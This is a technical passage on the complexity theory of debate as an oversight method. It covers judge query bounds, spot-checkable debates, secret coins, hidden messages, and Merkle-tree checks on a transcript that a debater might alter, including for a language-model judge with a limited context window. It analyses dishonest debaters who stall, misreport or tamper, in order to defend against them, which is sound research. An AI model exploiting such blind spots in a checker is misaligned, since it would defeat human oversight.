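For the converse, start with a judge that reads at most a·log₂ n bits. Each bit it reads can send it to one of two places next, so over all possible debates it reads fewer than n^a different places. The debaters can drop any round that contains no bit the judge could ever read. Later messages may depend on a dropped round, so the honest debater imagines that its opponent wrote a 0 there and carries on. That leaves a transcript of polynomial length. We can describe the judge completely with a polynomial-size table that gives the next place to look, or the verdict,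 for each possible sequence of bits read. Given this table, a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins.

The "/poly" is there because of the table. PSPACE/poly contains the problems that an algorithm with polynomial memory can solve if it also gets a polynomial-length advice string, which is the same for all questions of n bits and need not be computable. For example, suppose the answer to every n-bit question is yes exactly when the nth computer program eventually halts. No algorithm solves this problem, but its DQC is zero, because DQC allows a different judge for each length, and each judge can have the answer built in.

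A low DQC therefore means that a suitable judge exists at each length, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it. This matters little for ordinary problems in PSPACE, since the judge in the 2018 theorem is an explicit algorithm whose circuits are easy to construct.

### Is it really around 20?

A judge that reads at most ℓ bits can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, those places must include all n of the question's bits, because changing a bit the judge never looks at can't change the verdict. So ℓ must be greater than log₂ n. For the odd-or-even question about a million bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits, and cross-examination needs 23.

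For a million-bit input, 20 queries is the lower bound, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs only "around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that does the judge's checking, and "O(log n)" omits the exponent when that size is written as a power of n.

| Size of the checking circuit | Gates when n is a million | Bits read, at most |
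|---|---|---|
| n | 10⁶ | 23 |
| n² | 10¹² | 43 |
| n³ | 10¹⁸ | 63 |
| n⁶ | 10³⁶ | 123 |

Real problems lead to both small and large circuits. Drucker notes in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that quantified formulas have debates whose judge needs a circuit of size proportional to n. The paper's figure is nearly right for those debates, though the constant factor adds a few reads. For a problem that takes S bits of memory to solve, the standard construction gives a circuit of about S² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. On a million-bit question, a problem that needs a million bits of memory therefore gets 10¹² gates and 43 reads, and one that needs n³ bits gets 123 reads.

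These are upper bounds, and a cleverer protocol might need fewer reads. Proving that no protocol can use fewer for a particular problem would be very hard. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 reads would also show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best proven lower bound for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n. For a million-bit question in NP, log₂ n + 6 is about 26, so proving that 26 reads are necessary would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

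A counting argument shows that some functions need far more than 20 reads, without identifying one. Consider functions that depend on only 40 of the million bits. There are 2 to the power 2⁴⁰ of them, and 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹². A judge that reads at most 34 bits is a branching procedure with about 17 billion branch points, each labelled with one of about 34 billion places, so it can be written down in about 6 × 10¹¹ bits. There are therefore far fewer such judges than functions, and nearly all functions of 40 bits need at least 35 reads. A circuit of 10¹² gates is big enough to compute any of these functions, so the bound of 43 reads for circuits of that size is close to the number that some of them need.

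The correction barely changes the practical conclusion, since even 123 bits is only about 15 characters of plain text. As circuits grow, the transcript becomes too large to write out well before the judge has too much to read. Cross-examining a circuit of 10¹² gates requires a debater to write out a trillion one-bit values, or 125 gigabytes, and nobody could store the values of 10³⁶ gates.

Bits are also an odd unit for measuring human effort. Of the 43 bits, 40 are the address of one gate, which a person would read as a single page reference before looking at three symbols. Checking those symbols is easy if the dispute has been narrowed to a logic gate, but may be very hard if it has been narrowed to a judgement. For this reason, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* counts queries to human judgement instead of bits. It also limits the debaters' computing power.

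### Debates that a judge can spot-check

If a judge picks the place to check by tossing coins, it doesn't have to read an address. But a random check will usually miss a lie confined to one place. In a formula game with a million variables, one falsely reported value can decide the outcome, and a judge who looks at ten random values will almost certainly miss it.

Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor found a way around this problem in 1993 and published the full proof in 1995 as *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*. They imagine a voter too busy to hear more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. If the candidates choose the right format, the voter can still tell with near certainty who won.

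The judge tosses on the order of log n coins and needs to read only a constant number of bits of the transcript to decide any problem in PSPACE. The debaters finish writing before the judge tosses the coins. Which bits the judge reads depends only on the question and the coin tosses, not on the bits it has already read.

If the answer is yes, a prover who plays well always wins. If it is no, the prover wins at most half the time, so 20 independent checks bring the chance of a wrong verdict below one in a million. A judge can avoid wrong verdicts altogether by holding one debate on the question and another on its negation, but will then sometimes have to say that it doesn't know who won.

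The coins are essential. Condon and colleagues point out that a judge who tosses no coins and reads a constant number of bits can decide only the problems in P, which it could decide without any debate. If it reads a constant number of whole speeches instead, still without coins, it can decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

The proof has two stages, and the first reduces the judge's reading to a few whole speeches. The debaters play the formula game, but in each speech a debater restates the play so far and its answers to every line of play its opponent has opened up. The judge then reads the last speech from each side. If the two speeches share a complete set of values, the judge decides by testing the formula on those values.

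If they don't, someone has been stalling or misreporting. The judge then picks one of the prover's earlier speeches at random, together with the refuter's speech just before it, and compares them with the two final records. An honest debater's record only grows, so everything in its earlier speeches reappears in its last one. A dishonest debater who keeps the game from finishing can't maintain this consistency. When the formula has n variables and the refuter is honest, at most n − 1 of the prover's speeches would pass the test. With 100 variables and about 4,000 speeches, the judge is wrong at most 5% of the time.

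In the second stage, Condon and colleagues reduce what the judge reads from a few speeches to a few bits by making the debaters write in an error-correcting code. One of their codes replaces a message with the parities of all the sets of its positions, where a set's parity is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s. A three-bit message has eight such sets, so 101 becomes 01011010 and 100 becomes 00001111. These messages differ in one of their three places, but their encodings differ in four of eight. The encodings of any two different messages differ in exactly half their places, however similar the messages are. Comparing them at one random place therefore reveals a difference half the time, and ten such comparisons miss it about once in a thousand times.

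This code turns n bits into 2ⁿ, which is far too long for a whole speech. The paper therefore applies it only to small pieces, inside another code based on polynomials, so the total length stays polynomial.

Besides the encoded speeches, the judge needs a way to check who won, so the prover adds one last speech. This speech contains, for every possible outcome of the judge's coin flips, a proof that the judge from the first stage would have ruled for the prover. The proofs use the format of the PCP theorem, a 1992 result showing that any proof a computer can check in polynomial time can be rewritten so that random checks of a few bits expose a false proof with constant probability.

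The refuter might refuse to encode its speeches properly, so the last speech also includes the prover's encoded copies of them, with proofs that the copies match the originals bit by bit. The judge tests a random bit of a copy. If a refuter's speech isn't close to any valid encoding, the prover can prove that instead, so the refuter gains nothing from an invalid encoding.

In cross-examination, the refuter has to find the error and tell the judge where it is. Here the code spreads the error through the transcript so that the judge can find it by checking a few places at random.

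### Shorter transcripts

The spread-out version of a debate is much longer than the original. Drucker estimates that the 1995 approach makes the transcript grow at least as the cube of its original length, even with modern proof formats. Drucker's own 2011 construction needs a transcript of length s times some power of log s, where s is the size of the circuit that judges the ordinary debate. For s of a million, this shortens the transcript from something like 10¹⁸ bits to a million bits times the logarithmic factor. That factor could be large, since (log₂ s)³, for example, would be about 8,000.

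Much of the waste in the older method comes from having each debater restate everything in every speech. Drucker instead uses codes designed for two-way conversation over a noisy line, which tolerate corruption of a constant fraction of the symbols and make the conversation only a constant factor longer. The aim is stability, which means that when the right answer is no, the refuter can force a transcript that differs in a constant fraction of its places from every transcript the judge would accept. The prover then adds a final proof that the transcript is acceptable. Because the transcript is far from any acceptable one, random checks reveal that the proof is false.

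The debaters may not follow the code, and the code relies on combinatorial objects, called tree codes, that nobody knows how to construct efficiently. Drucker lets the debaters settle both problems: one of them proposes a tree code, and they hold a side debate, with a constant number of turns, on whether the tree code is good enough and whether the conversation used it correctly.

Drucker's judge decides where to look by tossing coins, and the number of coins is log₂ s plus a small term. In cross-examination, the refuter gives the judge an address, which also takes log₂ s bits, so the judge needs roughly the same amount of information about where to look in both protocols. According to Drucker, cutting the number of coins by a constant fraction would lead to a far faster algorithm for quantified formulas than any known.

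A constant number of reads can still be large. Suppose that one round of checking catches a lie 1% of the time (an invented figure). The judge then needs about 1,375 rounds to get the chance of missing the lie below one in a million, and each round reads several bits. The cross-examining judge would read much less, at 43 bits. The judge with a constant number of reads needs fewer once questions are long enough, but the theorem doesn't give that length.

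### Whether reading the question counts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider judges who toss coins. They prove that if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, a judge who is wrong at most a third of the time must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. This minimum is 17 bits for a million-bit question, and it grows without limit as questions get longer. This seems to conflict with the result of Condon and colleagues, whose judge always reads the same number of bits.

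Both theorems are correct, and they don't conflict because they count different things. In the 2026 model, reading the question counts toward the judge's limit. In the 1995 model, only reading the transcript counts, so the judge can read the whole question. This makes a large difference in the odd-or-even problem, where a judge who can read all million bits of the question can count the 1s itself and needs nothing from the debaters.

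For each position i, the proof of the lower bound uses two questions that differ only at bit i and have opposite answers. It constructs a transcript in which the refuter says what it would honestly say about the question whose answer is no, and the prover says what it would honestly say about the other. That transcript could arise from either question. The judge has to give opposite verdicts in the two cases, and only bit i of the question distinguishes them.

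Once its coin flips are fixed, a judge who reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits has fewer than n/8 places it could look. For at least 7/8 of the positions, it never sees the bit that matters, so it is wrong about one of the two questions. If the pair and the question within it are random, the judge errs at least 7/16 of the time, which is more than a third. The transcript can help by including the position of the bit to look at in the question, but the judge has to read about log₂ n bits to learn one position among n.

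The bound would not apply if the question came in an error-correcting code, because no two valid questions would then differ in only one bit. But someone would have to encode the question, and a judge who left this to a debater would need a way to check the encoding against the original.

Letting the judge toss coins can't reduce the 2026 measure by much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a coin-tossing judge can decide a debate by reading q bits, a judge without coins can do so by reading fewer than q + log₂(N) + 10 bits, where N is the combined length of the question and transcript.

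Which model better fits a real overseer depends on whether the question itself is long. If the question is one sentence and the debate about it fills a thousand pages, reading the question takes almost no effort, and the 1995 count is the natural one. If the question is whether a million-line program contains a security hole, the overseer can't read the question either, and the logarithmic bound applies.

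## Theorems on secret coins and messages hidden from one debater

A judge with logarithmic memory that hears a debate once and tosses no coins can decide only the problems in P. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* proves (Theorem 25) that the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if it tosses O(log n) coins that the debaters don't see. In this result, the judge stays silent, each debater hears everything the other says, and the debate ends in polynomial time. The judge can also decide every problem in PSPACE without coins if the refuter can send it messages that the prover doesn't see.

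### Stating every value twice

In the formula game, a one-pass judge hears the values in the order the debaters choose them, but needs them clause by clause. The protocol behind Theorem 25 makes the debaters state the values in both orders. Take the small formula used earlier to prove the PSPACE theorem:

$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \exists z:\quad (x \lor y)\ \land\ (\lnot y \lor z)\ \land\ (y \lor \lnot z)$$

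It is true, because the prover can set x true and z equal to y. Suppose the refuter sets y false, so the prover sets z false too. Each debater states the value of its own variables once for every clause in which they occur, first grouped by variable and then grouped by clause:

| List | Statements, in order |
|---|---|
| By variable | x true in clause 1; y false in clauses 1, 2 and 3; z false in clauses 2 and 3 |
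| By clause | Clause 1: x true, y false. Clause 2: y false, z false. Clause 3: y false, z false |

While hearing the first list, the judge checks that each variable keeps one value, which is easy because all the statements about a variable appear together. While hearing the second, it tests the clauses one at a time. Neither check requires it to remember more than a few symbols and its place in the formula. The judge must still make sure that the second list repeats the values in the first.

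The refuter is losing this debate, and its only hope is to change a value. In its second list, it says that y is true in clause 2. Since z is false, clause 2 now fails, and the refuter appears to have won. The judge therefore compares the refuter's two lists and, if they differ, rules for the prover. If every clause had held, the judge would have compared the prover's lists instead. The judge never needs to check the apparent loser's lists, because any changes the loser made did not help it win.

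To compare two long lists with little memory, the judge uses a fingerprint, a method due to Richard Lipton. Each possible statement has a number. The judge secretly picks a prime p and a number r, adds r to each item, multiplies the results together, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by p:

$$\text{fingerprint} = \prod_i (x_i + r) \bmod p$$

Suppose "y false in clause 1" is item 3, "y false in clause 2" is item 7, "y false in clause 3" is item 12, and "y true in clause 2" is item 8. The refuter's first list is then {3, 7, 12} and its second is {3, 8, 12}. With r = 5 and p = 101, the first list gives 8 × 12 × 17 = 1,632, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 101. The second gives 8 × 13 × 17 = 1,768, which leaves 51. The fingerprints differ, so the judge knows the refuter changed something.

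The order of the items doesn't affect a product, so the judge can compare the lists even though the debaters arranged them differently. The judge also never has to store a list, because it multiplies each new item into a running product and then forgets the item.

Two different lists can have the same fingerprint for some values of r. Here the fingerprints agree only when r is 89 or 98, because one of the shared factors is then a multiple of 101 and both products become zero. The judge would catch the refuter for the other 98 of the 100 possible values. In general, once p is fixed, the fingerprints of two lists of m items are polynomials in r of degree at most m, so if the polynomials differ, they agree for at most m values of r. Lipton's method picks p at random from the primes between (bm)² and 2(bm)², where b is the number of bits in an item. This makes m values a tiny fraction of the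 possibilities, and it makes the two polynomials unlikely to become identical modulo p.

For a formula of a million symbols, an item needs about 41 bits: 20 for the variable, 20 for the clause and one for the value. The prime p then has at most 52 bits. The judge keeps p, r and two running products per debater, one for each list. These fingerprints take about 310 bits, and the judge also keeps a few pointers into the formula. Without coins, a one-pass judge who wrote down the values could need hundreds of thousands of bits.

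With only a logarithmic number of coins, the judge can't choose p and r quite as freely as Lipton's method assumes. The paper uses a procedure from work by Anne Condon and Richard Ladner that picks a suitable pair with probability ¾. The judge can reduce the remaining error by repeating the debate a fixed number of times and taking the majority result.

Condon and Ladner used fingerprints for a judge who faces only a prover. Condon reports in *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* that such a judge, with logarithmic memory and a logarithmic number of secret coins, can verify exactly the problems in NP. Without coins, the judge can verify only those in NL. So a few secret coins let a judge with logarithmic memory verify the same problems as a polynomial-time judge who remembers everything. These are the problems in NP when the judge hears only a prover, and those in PSPACE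 when the judge hears both debaters.

### Looking at one random position

*The Complexity of Debate Checking* also gives a cruder protocol (Theorem 24) that needs no arithmetic but takes far more time and coins. The debaters argue about a computation in which the prover makes the "there is" choices and the refuter makes the "for all" choices. After every step, the refuter writes out a snapshot of the computer's memory. If the right answer is yes and the prover chooses well, the refuter can reach a "no" only by putting an error in one of the snapshots.

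Before each run, the judge secretly picks a position. As the snapshots go by, it remembers the three symbols starting there and checks whether the same three places in the next snapshot follow correctly. Then it does the same for the next pair. An error that affects only one position escapes unless the judge happens to have picked it, so the debaters have to go through the computation again and again. For snapshots of length L and an error probability ε, the number of runs is

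$$\lceil \ln(1/\varepsilon) \rceil \cdot L$$

With snapshots of 1,000 symbols and a 1% error, ln 100 is about 4.6, which rounds up to 5, so the judge needs 5,000 runs. In this protocol, each run contains 1,000 snapshots, or a million symbols, for a total of 5 billion symbols. A person reading 1,500 characters a minute without a break would take more than six years to read them all. The judge also needs about 10 coins per run, or 50,000 in total.

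All of this still takes only polynomial resources, but fingerprints take far fewer because they let the judge notice a change to a single value without tracking it. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* uses error-correcting codes for a similar purpose, with a judge who can read a stored transcript at random places.

### When the debaters can see the coins

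The one-pass judge has to choose p and r before the first list begins. If the debaters see this choice, the refuter can look for a false second list with the same fingerprint as its first. If the refuter has 50 values to state, there are about 10¹⁵ possible second lists and fewer than a million possible fingerprints, so it will very probably find many matches.

No other protocol can get around this with public coins, unless P equals PSPACE. When the coins are public, everyone knows exactly what state the judge is in. The debate is then like backgammon on a board with polynomially many positions, and a computer can solve it backwards. Let p(i) be the prover's chance of winning from configuration i, and let j and k be the two configurations that can come next. Then

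$$p(i)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,(p(j)+p(k)) & \text{if the judge tosses a coin}\\ \max(p(j),p(k)) & \text{if the prover speaks}\\ \min(p(j),p(k)) & \text{if the refuter speaks}\end{cases}$$

If the debate must end within polynomially many steps, the computer fills in a table of polynomial size, working from the last step back to the first. The judge therefore decides only problems in P, all of which it could decide without coins.

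Without a time limit, play can return to the same configuration, so working backwards no longer determines each configuration's value. Condon used linear programming to solve the version with a prover but no refuter, which shows that this judge can also decide exactly the problems in P. With a refuter, the equations contain both a maximum and a minimum, so linear programming doesn't directly apply. Her book on game automata, machines that model games with coin tosses, shows that the resulting problems are in NP. According to *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, this NP bound is strong evidence that secrecy increases a log-memory judge's power, since with secret coins the judge can decide the problems in PSPACE.

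Secret coins prevent the backward solution because a debater that doesn't know r can't choose one statement for r = 5 and another for r = 6. It has to choose a statement that works well on average over the judge's possible configurations. From the debaters' point of view, the game's position is a probability distribution over those configurations, and there can be exponentially many of these distributions.

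We can represent each possible statement by a matrix whose entries are the probabilities that the judge moves from one configuration to another. The debaters take turns picking matrices, and the product determines the chance that the prover wins. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* uses this to define a "quantified max word problem", in which one player tries to make the product large and the other tries to keep it small. Unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the result to within a factor of any fixed power of n, even n¹⁰⁰.

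A fixed number of secret coins isn't enough to decide problems outside P. With 10 coins, the judge is equivalent to 1,024 judges without coins, all listening to the same debate. If each has 20 bits of memory, a single machine can follow them all with 20,480 bits. That is a constant multiple of the original memory, so the debate can still be solved in polynomial time. But if the number of coins grows as log n, a million-symbol question gets 20 coins, and the machine has to follow about a million judges with 20 million bits of memory between them.

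### A judge with only a fixed number of internal states

Secret coins also help a judge whose memory doesn't grow with the length of the question. Without them, it can decide only the regular languages, however well the debaters argue. Theorem 17 of *The Complexity of Debate Checking* shows that a fixed number of secret coins lets this judge decide every language in P. Increasing its memory to logarithmic doesn't let it decide any more languages unless it also gets more coins.

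A computer can check whether a string is a palindrome by using two pointers that start at opposite ends and move inwards. A judge with a fixed number of states can't store a pointer, but it does have one read head that it can move along the string. So the prover announces the symbols at both pointers at every step, and the judge tosses a coin to decide which pointer to follow with its read head. On the string *abca*, the left pointer is at *b* at the second step and the right one is at *c*. To make them match, the prover has to misreport one of them, and the judge catches the lie with probability ½. If the judge repeats the check ten times with a fresh coin each time, the chance that it misses every lie is 1 in 1,024.

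This works for every problem in P because K. N. King proved that any such problem can be solved by an alternating machine whose only memory is a fixed set of states and a fixed number of pointers into the question. In the debate, the prover and refuter choose the machine's next steps, the prover also reports what all the pointers read, and the judge secretly follows one pointer. Say and Yakaryılmaz introduced the technique for a judge with a prover and no refuter. In *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness* (2012), they show that such a judge, with a fixed number of states and coins, can verify exactly the problems in NL.

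For judges with constant memory, theorists can prove that secrecy helps, without assuming anything about P and PSPACE. Condon's survey includes a proof by Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer that no such judge can verify palindromes with a single prover if its coins are public. If the strings are long enough, there are two palindromes whose first halves differ but affect the judge in almost the same way. When the judge is given the first half of one joined to the second half of the other, a dishonest prover can answer as if the string were whichever palindrome the judge is currently reading a half of.

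In the 2015 version of the debate protocol, a lying prover could avoid losing by never letting the debate end. If it misreports a pointer that the judge isn't following, the simulated computation becomes fictitious, and the prover may be able to keep it going forever. The judge then never gets to start another round with fresh coins. If an endless debate counts as an error, the protocol's guarantee is very weak. With four pointers, its error bound is 15/32, or about 47%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

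In September 2026, Gezer showed how to make this error as small as desired while keeping the judge's states and coins fixed. The new rule lets the refuter concede a round, which it does as soon as the prover misreports a pointer. If the judge is following that pointer, it has seen the lie and rules against the prover. Otherwise, the next round starts with a new secret choice.

The refuter gives up a round when the prover lies because it can't prove the lie to a judge who was following another pointer, and continuing would let the prover stall. A prover with a false case has to lie in every round to avoid losing, and each lie carries a fixed risk of being caught. Gezer's general bound for a machine with four pointers is that the judge misses a lie at most 7/8 of the time. Getting the error below 1% then takes 35 rounds and 70 coins, however long the question is. If the answer is yes, an honest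 prover always wins.

Half the pointers in this construction serve as a timer that counts up to a polynomial number of steps, and the machine rejects if it hasn't finished by then. If the debater who is right follows the protocol, the debate ends in polynomial time whatever the other does. If neither debater follows it, the debate may never end, and Gezer leaves open whether a different protocol could guarantee that every debate ends.

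### What the refuter can do with hidden messages

In 1979, John Reif studied games in which one player can hide some moves from the other. In the corresponding debates, the refuter sees everything and can send the judge messages that the prover doesn't see. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* compares the prover to a deaf debater who knows only what the refuter chooses to write on a board.

In the formula game, a message hidden from the prover can replace coins. Before play begins, the refuter secretly tells the judge the number of a clause that it says will be false. The judge remembers this number and, as the debaters state their values, looks up each variable in the formula and notes whether its value makes the chosen clause true. If the formula is true, the prover can satisfy every clause, so it doesn't need to know which one the judge is watching. For a million-symbol formula, the judge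 needs only about 40 bits of memory, mostly for the numbers of the clause and the current variable.

To see what secrecy contributes, take the false version of the small formula, in which the prover must choose z before the refuter chooses y. If the prover is going to set z true, the refuter secretly names clause 3, (y ∨ ¬z), and later sets y false, which makes the clause false. If the refuter named clause 3 openly, the prover would set z false and satisfy it.

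But the refuter needs to know in advance what the prover will do. If it names clause 3 and the prover sets z false, clause 3 holds and the refuter loses, although the formula is false. It should have named clause 2 and set y true. The mathematical definition of these debates avoids this problem by requiring only that, for every fixed strategy of the prover, some sequence of moves by the refuter wins. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* uses this definition to explain how the refuter could know about an error before the prover has made it. A real refuter might not be able to predict its opponent. If the prover chose z by tossing its own coin, the refuter would name the right clause only half the time, and with many clauses its chances could be far worse. The fingerprint protocol doesn't have this weakness, since both debaters can respond to what they have heard.

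Theorem 13 of the paper shows that a coinless judge with logarithmic memory and polynomial time can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE using debates with hidden messages. The proof starts from Condon's result that a judge with secret coins, logarithmic memory and polynomial time can verify every problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover. This judge can also be designed never to reject an honest prover. In the debate, the refuter secretly supplies the judge's coin tosses and openly asks the questions that the judge would have asked. Demirci and Say had already pointed out that coins can become hidden moves in this way.

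The guarantee that an honest prover wins on every coin sequence matters because the refuter chooses the coins. If an honest prover lost on even one sequence in a billion, the refuter could always choose that one. With the guarantee, the refuter can't defeat a prover who is right, but can still expose one who is wrong by choosing suitable coins.

Hidden messages don't help a polynomial-time judge who can store the transcript. Peterson and Reif showed that such a judge can run the same debate with every message public. The refuter says "pass" wherever it would have sent a hidden message, then reveals those messages after the prover's last message, and the judge puts everything in order. In the formula game, the refuter therefore names the clause at the end, when a judge with limited memory would no longer remember the variables' values.

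### The protocols that take exponential time

If a log-memory judge has no coins and no time limit, hidden messages expand the class of problems it can decide from P to EXPTIME. The prover writes out successive snapshots of a computation that uses polynomial memory, and the refuter openly chooses some of the steps. When the refuter expects an error, it secretly tells the judge where to look. The judge remembers that position and a few symbols, then checks the same place in the next snapshot.

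EXPTIME is also an upper bound. The prover doesn't know which configuration the judge is in, only which ones are possible given what it has heard, so a computer solving the game backwards has to consider every set of possible configurations. A judge with 200 configurations has 2²⁰⁰ such sets, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. When the number of configurations is polynomial, the number of sets is exponential, and so is the time needed to solve the game.

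These debates are far too long to carry out, since a computation with only 100 bits of memory can run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If the refuter has to hide everything it says from the other debater, the judge can decide the problems in PSPACE instead, but the known protocol still takes exponential time.

With constant memory, hidden messages and no coins, the judge can decide the problems solvable in time 2^(cn) for some constant c. A fixed number of secret coins raises this to EXPTIME, though with an error probability that can be close to ½. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) shows how such a judge can get a small error if it may toss any number of coins. A small error is difficult to get because the refuter is supposed to mark the same place in consecutive snapshots, and the judge can't count far enough to check this.

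The judge compares the two positions by chance instead, with a method adapted from Rūsiņš Freivalds. Call the positions j and k, and let l be a number that controls the error. While listening, the judge tosses three batches of coins:

- If either 4lj + l tosses or another 4lk + l tosses all come up heads, it rules for the prover.
- Otherwise, if 2l(j + k) further tosses all come up heads, it compares the marked symbols and decides the debate on that basis.
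- In every other case, it forgets the complaint and keeps listening.

If j and k are equal, the judge is much more likely to compare the symbols than to rule for the prover without looking at them. If they differ, the smaller one makes the judge more likely to rule for the prover. With l = 9, a correct complaint by the refuter is at least 128 times as likely to succeed as to fail.

But all of these events are extremely rare. At position 1,000, the judge compares the symbols only after 36,000 heads in a row, which happens about once in 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ complaints, a number with nearly 11,000 digits. Demirci and colleagues prove that the debate takes only polynomial time for problems in P, because the snapshots then have logarithmic length. Even so, with these coin counts, checking a complaint about position 20 requires 720 heads in a row, which happens about once in 10²¹⁷ attempts. For problems in P,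 Gezer's protocol is far more practical and doesn't need hidden messages.

Condon's survey describes an even longer protocol for a log-memory judge with secret coins, one prover and no time limit. The judge can verify every problem in EXPTIME by having the prover go through randomly chosen paths in the tree of a computation. To cover the whole tree with high probability, the prover has to repeat this 2^(2^p(n)) times, where p is a polynomial. If p(n) is only 10, this is about 10³⁰⁸ repetitions.

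### Questioning the debaters separately

So far, the judge has only listened to both debaters. In 1989, Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir considered a judge who questions two opposing provers, neither of whom hears the other's conversation with the judge. They found that this judge needs only constant memory to decide every problem that an algorithm can solve, and eventually reaches a verdict with probability 1.

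The judge can use the debaters as its memory. Condon describes how Feige and Shamir do this for two provers who can't communicate. To store a bit, the judge could toss a coin, tell one prover the result, and tell the other whether the stored bit matches it. Each prover sees only a bit that looks random, but the judge can combine their answers to recover the stored bit.

*The Complexity of Debate Checking* shows that the refuter can see everything the prover says without reducing what this judge can decide, as long as the prover still can't see the refuter's messages. The proof borrows a technique from Feige and Shamir to prevent endless stalling. After every move, the judge tosses a coin and tells both debaters the result, and if it lands heads, they start again. To get through a calculation of 1,000 symbols, the debaters need about 1,000 tails in a row, which would take on the order of 10³⁰¹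 attempts. The theorem therefore offers no practical way around a shortage of memory.

Separate questioning also helps a polynomial-time judge, though one with more memory. Feige and Joe Kilian proved that such a judge can decide every problem in EXPTIME if it questions the debaters separately. A silent polynomial-time judge can decide only problems in PSPACE, whatever coins it tosses and whatever the refuter hides.

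The table below gives the results for a silent judge who hears the debate once. "Secret" and "public" describe the coins, and "some hidden" means the refuter may send messages the prover can't see.

| Memory | Coins | Refuter's messages | Length of debate | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | All open | Polynomial is enough | Regular languages |
| Constant | Fixed number, secret | All open | Polynomial if the debater who is right follows the protocol | P |
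| Constant | None | Some hidden | No limit | Those solvable in time 2^O(n) |
| Constant | Fixed number, secret | Some hidden | No limit | EXPTIME |
| Logarithmic | None | All open | Polynomial | P |
| Logarithmic | Fixed number, secret | All open | Polynomial | P |
| Logarithmic | Any number, public | All open | Polynomial | P |
| Logarithmic | Any number, public | All open | No limit | All of P, and nothing outside NP |
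| Logarithmic | Order of log n, secret | All open | Polynomial | PSPACE |
| Logarithmic | None | Some hidden | Polynomial | PSPACE |
| Logarithmic | None | All hidden | Exponential | PSPACE |
| Logarithmic | None | Some hidden | Exponential | EXPTIME |

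## Notes, outside storage and context windows as the judge's memory

A judge with limited memory can take notes, have a clerk keep the record, or leave the transcript on storage that the debaters might be able to alter. Each option extends the judge's memory but requires it to trust the notes, the clerk or the storage. The same choices arise when the judge is a language model, if the debate is too long for its context window (the text it can attend to at one time).

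### Notes and clerks

A notebook that the judge writes in and re-reads counts as working memory, so the law linking memory to computational power applies to the judge's head and notebook together. At eight bits per character, ten pages of 2,000 characters each hold about 160,000 bits. In a formula debate the judge writes down one bit per variable, so ten pages can hold about 160,000 variables.

The judge has to trust that it copied correctly and that nobody else writes in the notebook. Knowing what to write down is harder. In a formula debate, the judge knows in advance that it will need the variables' values, but in a debate about immigration policy, it has to guess which remarks will matter later.

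A clerk who stores the transcript and reads back any statement by number turns a one-pass judge into a look-up judge. This helps a judge with very little memory much more than a slightly bigger notebook would, because logarithmic memory is then enough for every problem in PSPACE. The clerk doesn't need to understand the argument, but it has to record every statement in order and under the right name, change nothing afterwards, and return the exact statement the judge requests.

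The judge is safer asking the clerk for a statement by number than by topic. If the judge asks whether the prover ever gave a different figure for the cost and the clerk says no, the judge can't confirm this without going through the whole record. In cross-examination, the refuter searches the record and gives the statement's number, so the clerk only has to fetch it.

### Checking storage that a debater could alter

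Suppose the record is on a server that one of the debaters may have broken into. According to Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, the study of this problem goes back to Blum, Evans, Gemmell, Kannan and Naor, who introduced the memory checker in 1991. A memory checker is a program that sits between a user and an unreliable store. For each read or write, it makes its own queries to the store and checks the answers against a small local memory that nobody else can change. With high probability, it then either gives the user the right value or reports a fault.

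A common way to build one is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Clarke, Gassend and colleagues (2002), in *Offline Authentication of Untrusted Storage*, cite several earlier systems that use such trees to check untrusted storage after every operation. The tree needs a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string, here 256 bits. It also needs the function to be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can in practice find two texts with the same hash. For a transcript of 1,024 statements, it works like this:

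1. The judge hashes each statement as it hears it, which gives 1,024 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 512. It does the same to those, and so on, until a single hash is left, called the root.
3. It keeps the root and leaves the statements and all the other hashes on the server.
4. To read statement 6 later, it asks the server for that statement and ten hashes. They cover statement 5, then statements 7–8, 1–4, 9–16, 17–32, 33–64, 65–128, 129–256, 257–512 and 513–1,024.
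5. It hashes statement 6, joins the result to the hash of statement 5, hashes the pair, and continues through the other nine. If it ends up with the root it kept, it accepts the statement.

The ten hashes take up 320 bytes and together cover the other 1,023 statements. Doubling the length of the transcript adds one hash, so a transcript of about a million statements needs 20.

If the server returns an altered statement 6, the judge will compute the right root only if two different inputs along the path have the same hash, and collision resistance means nobody can find such a pair. The server can't pass off statement 7 as statement 6 either, because the statement's number determines whether each hash goes on the left or the right when the judge joins them.

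The judge can build the tree with little memory. As soon as it has the hashes of two neighbouring blocks of equal size, it merges them and forgets both. For 1,024 statements it never holds more than 11 hashes, or 2,816 bits, and at the end it holds only the 256-bit root. The root doesn't have to be secret, but the judge must compute it from the statements it heard. If a debater supplied the root, the check would show only that the server's answer matches what that debater stored. A human judge can't compute these hashes by hand, so they also have to trust the device that computes them.

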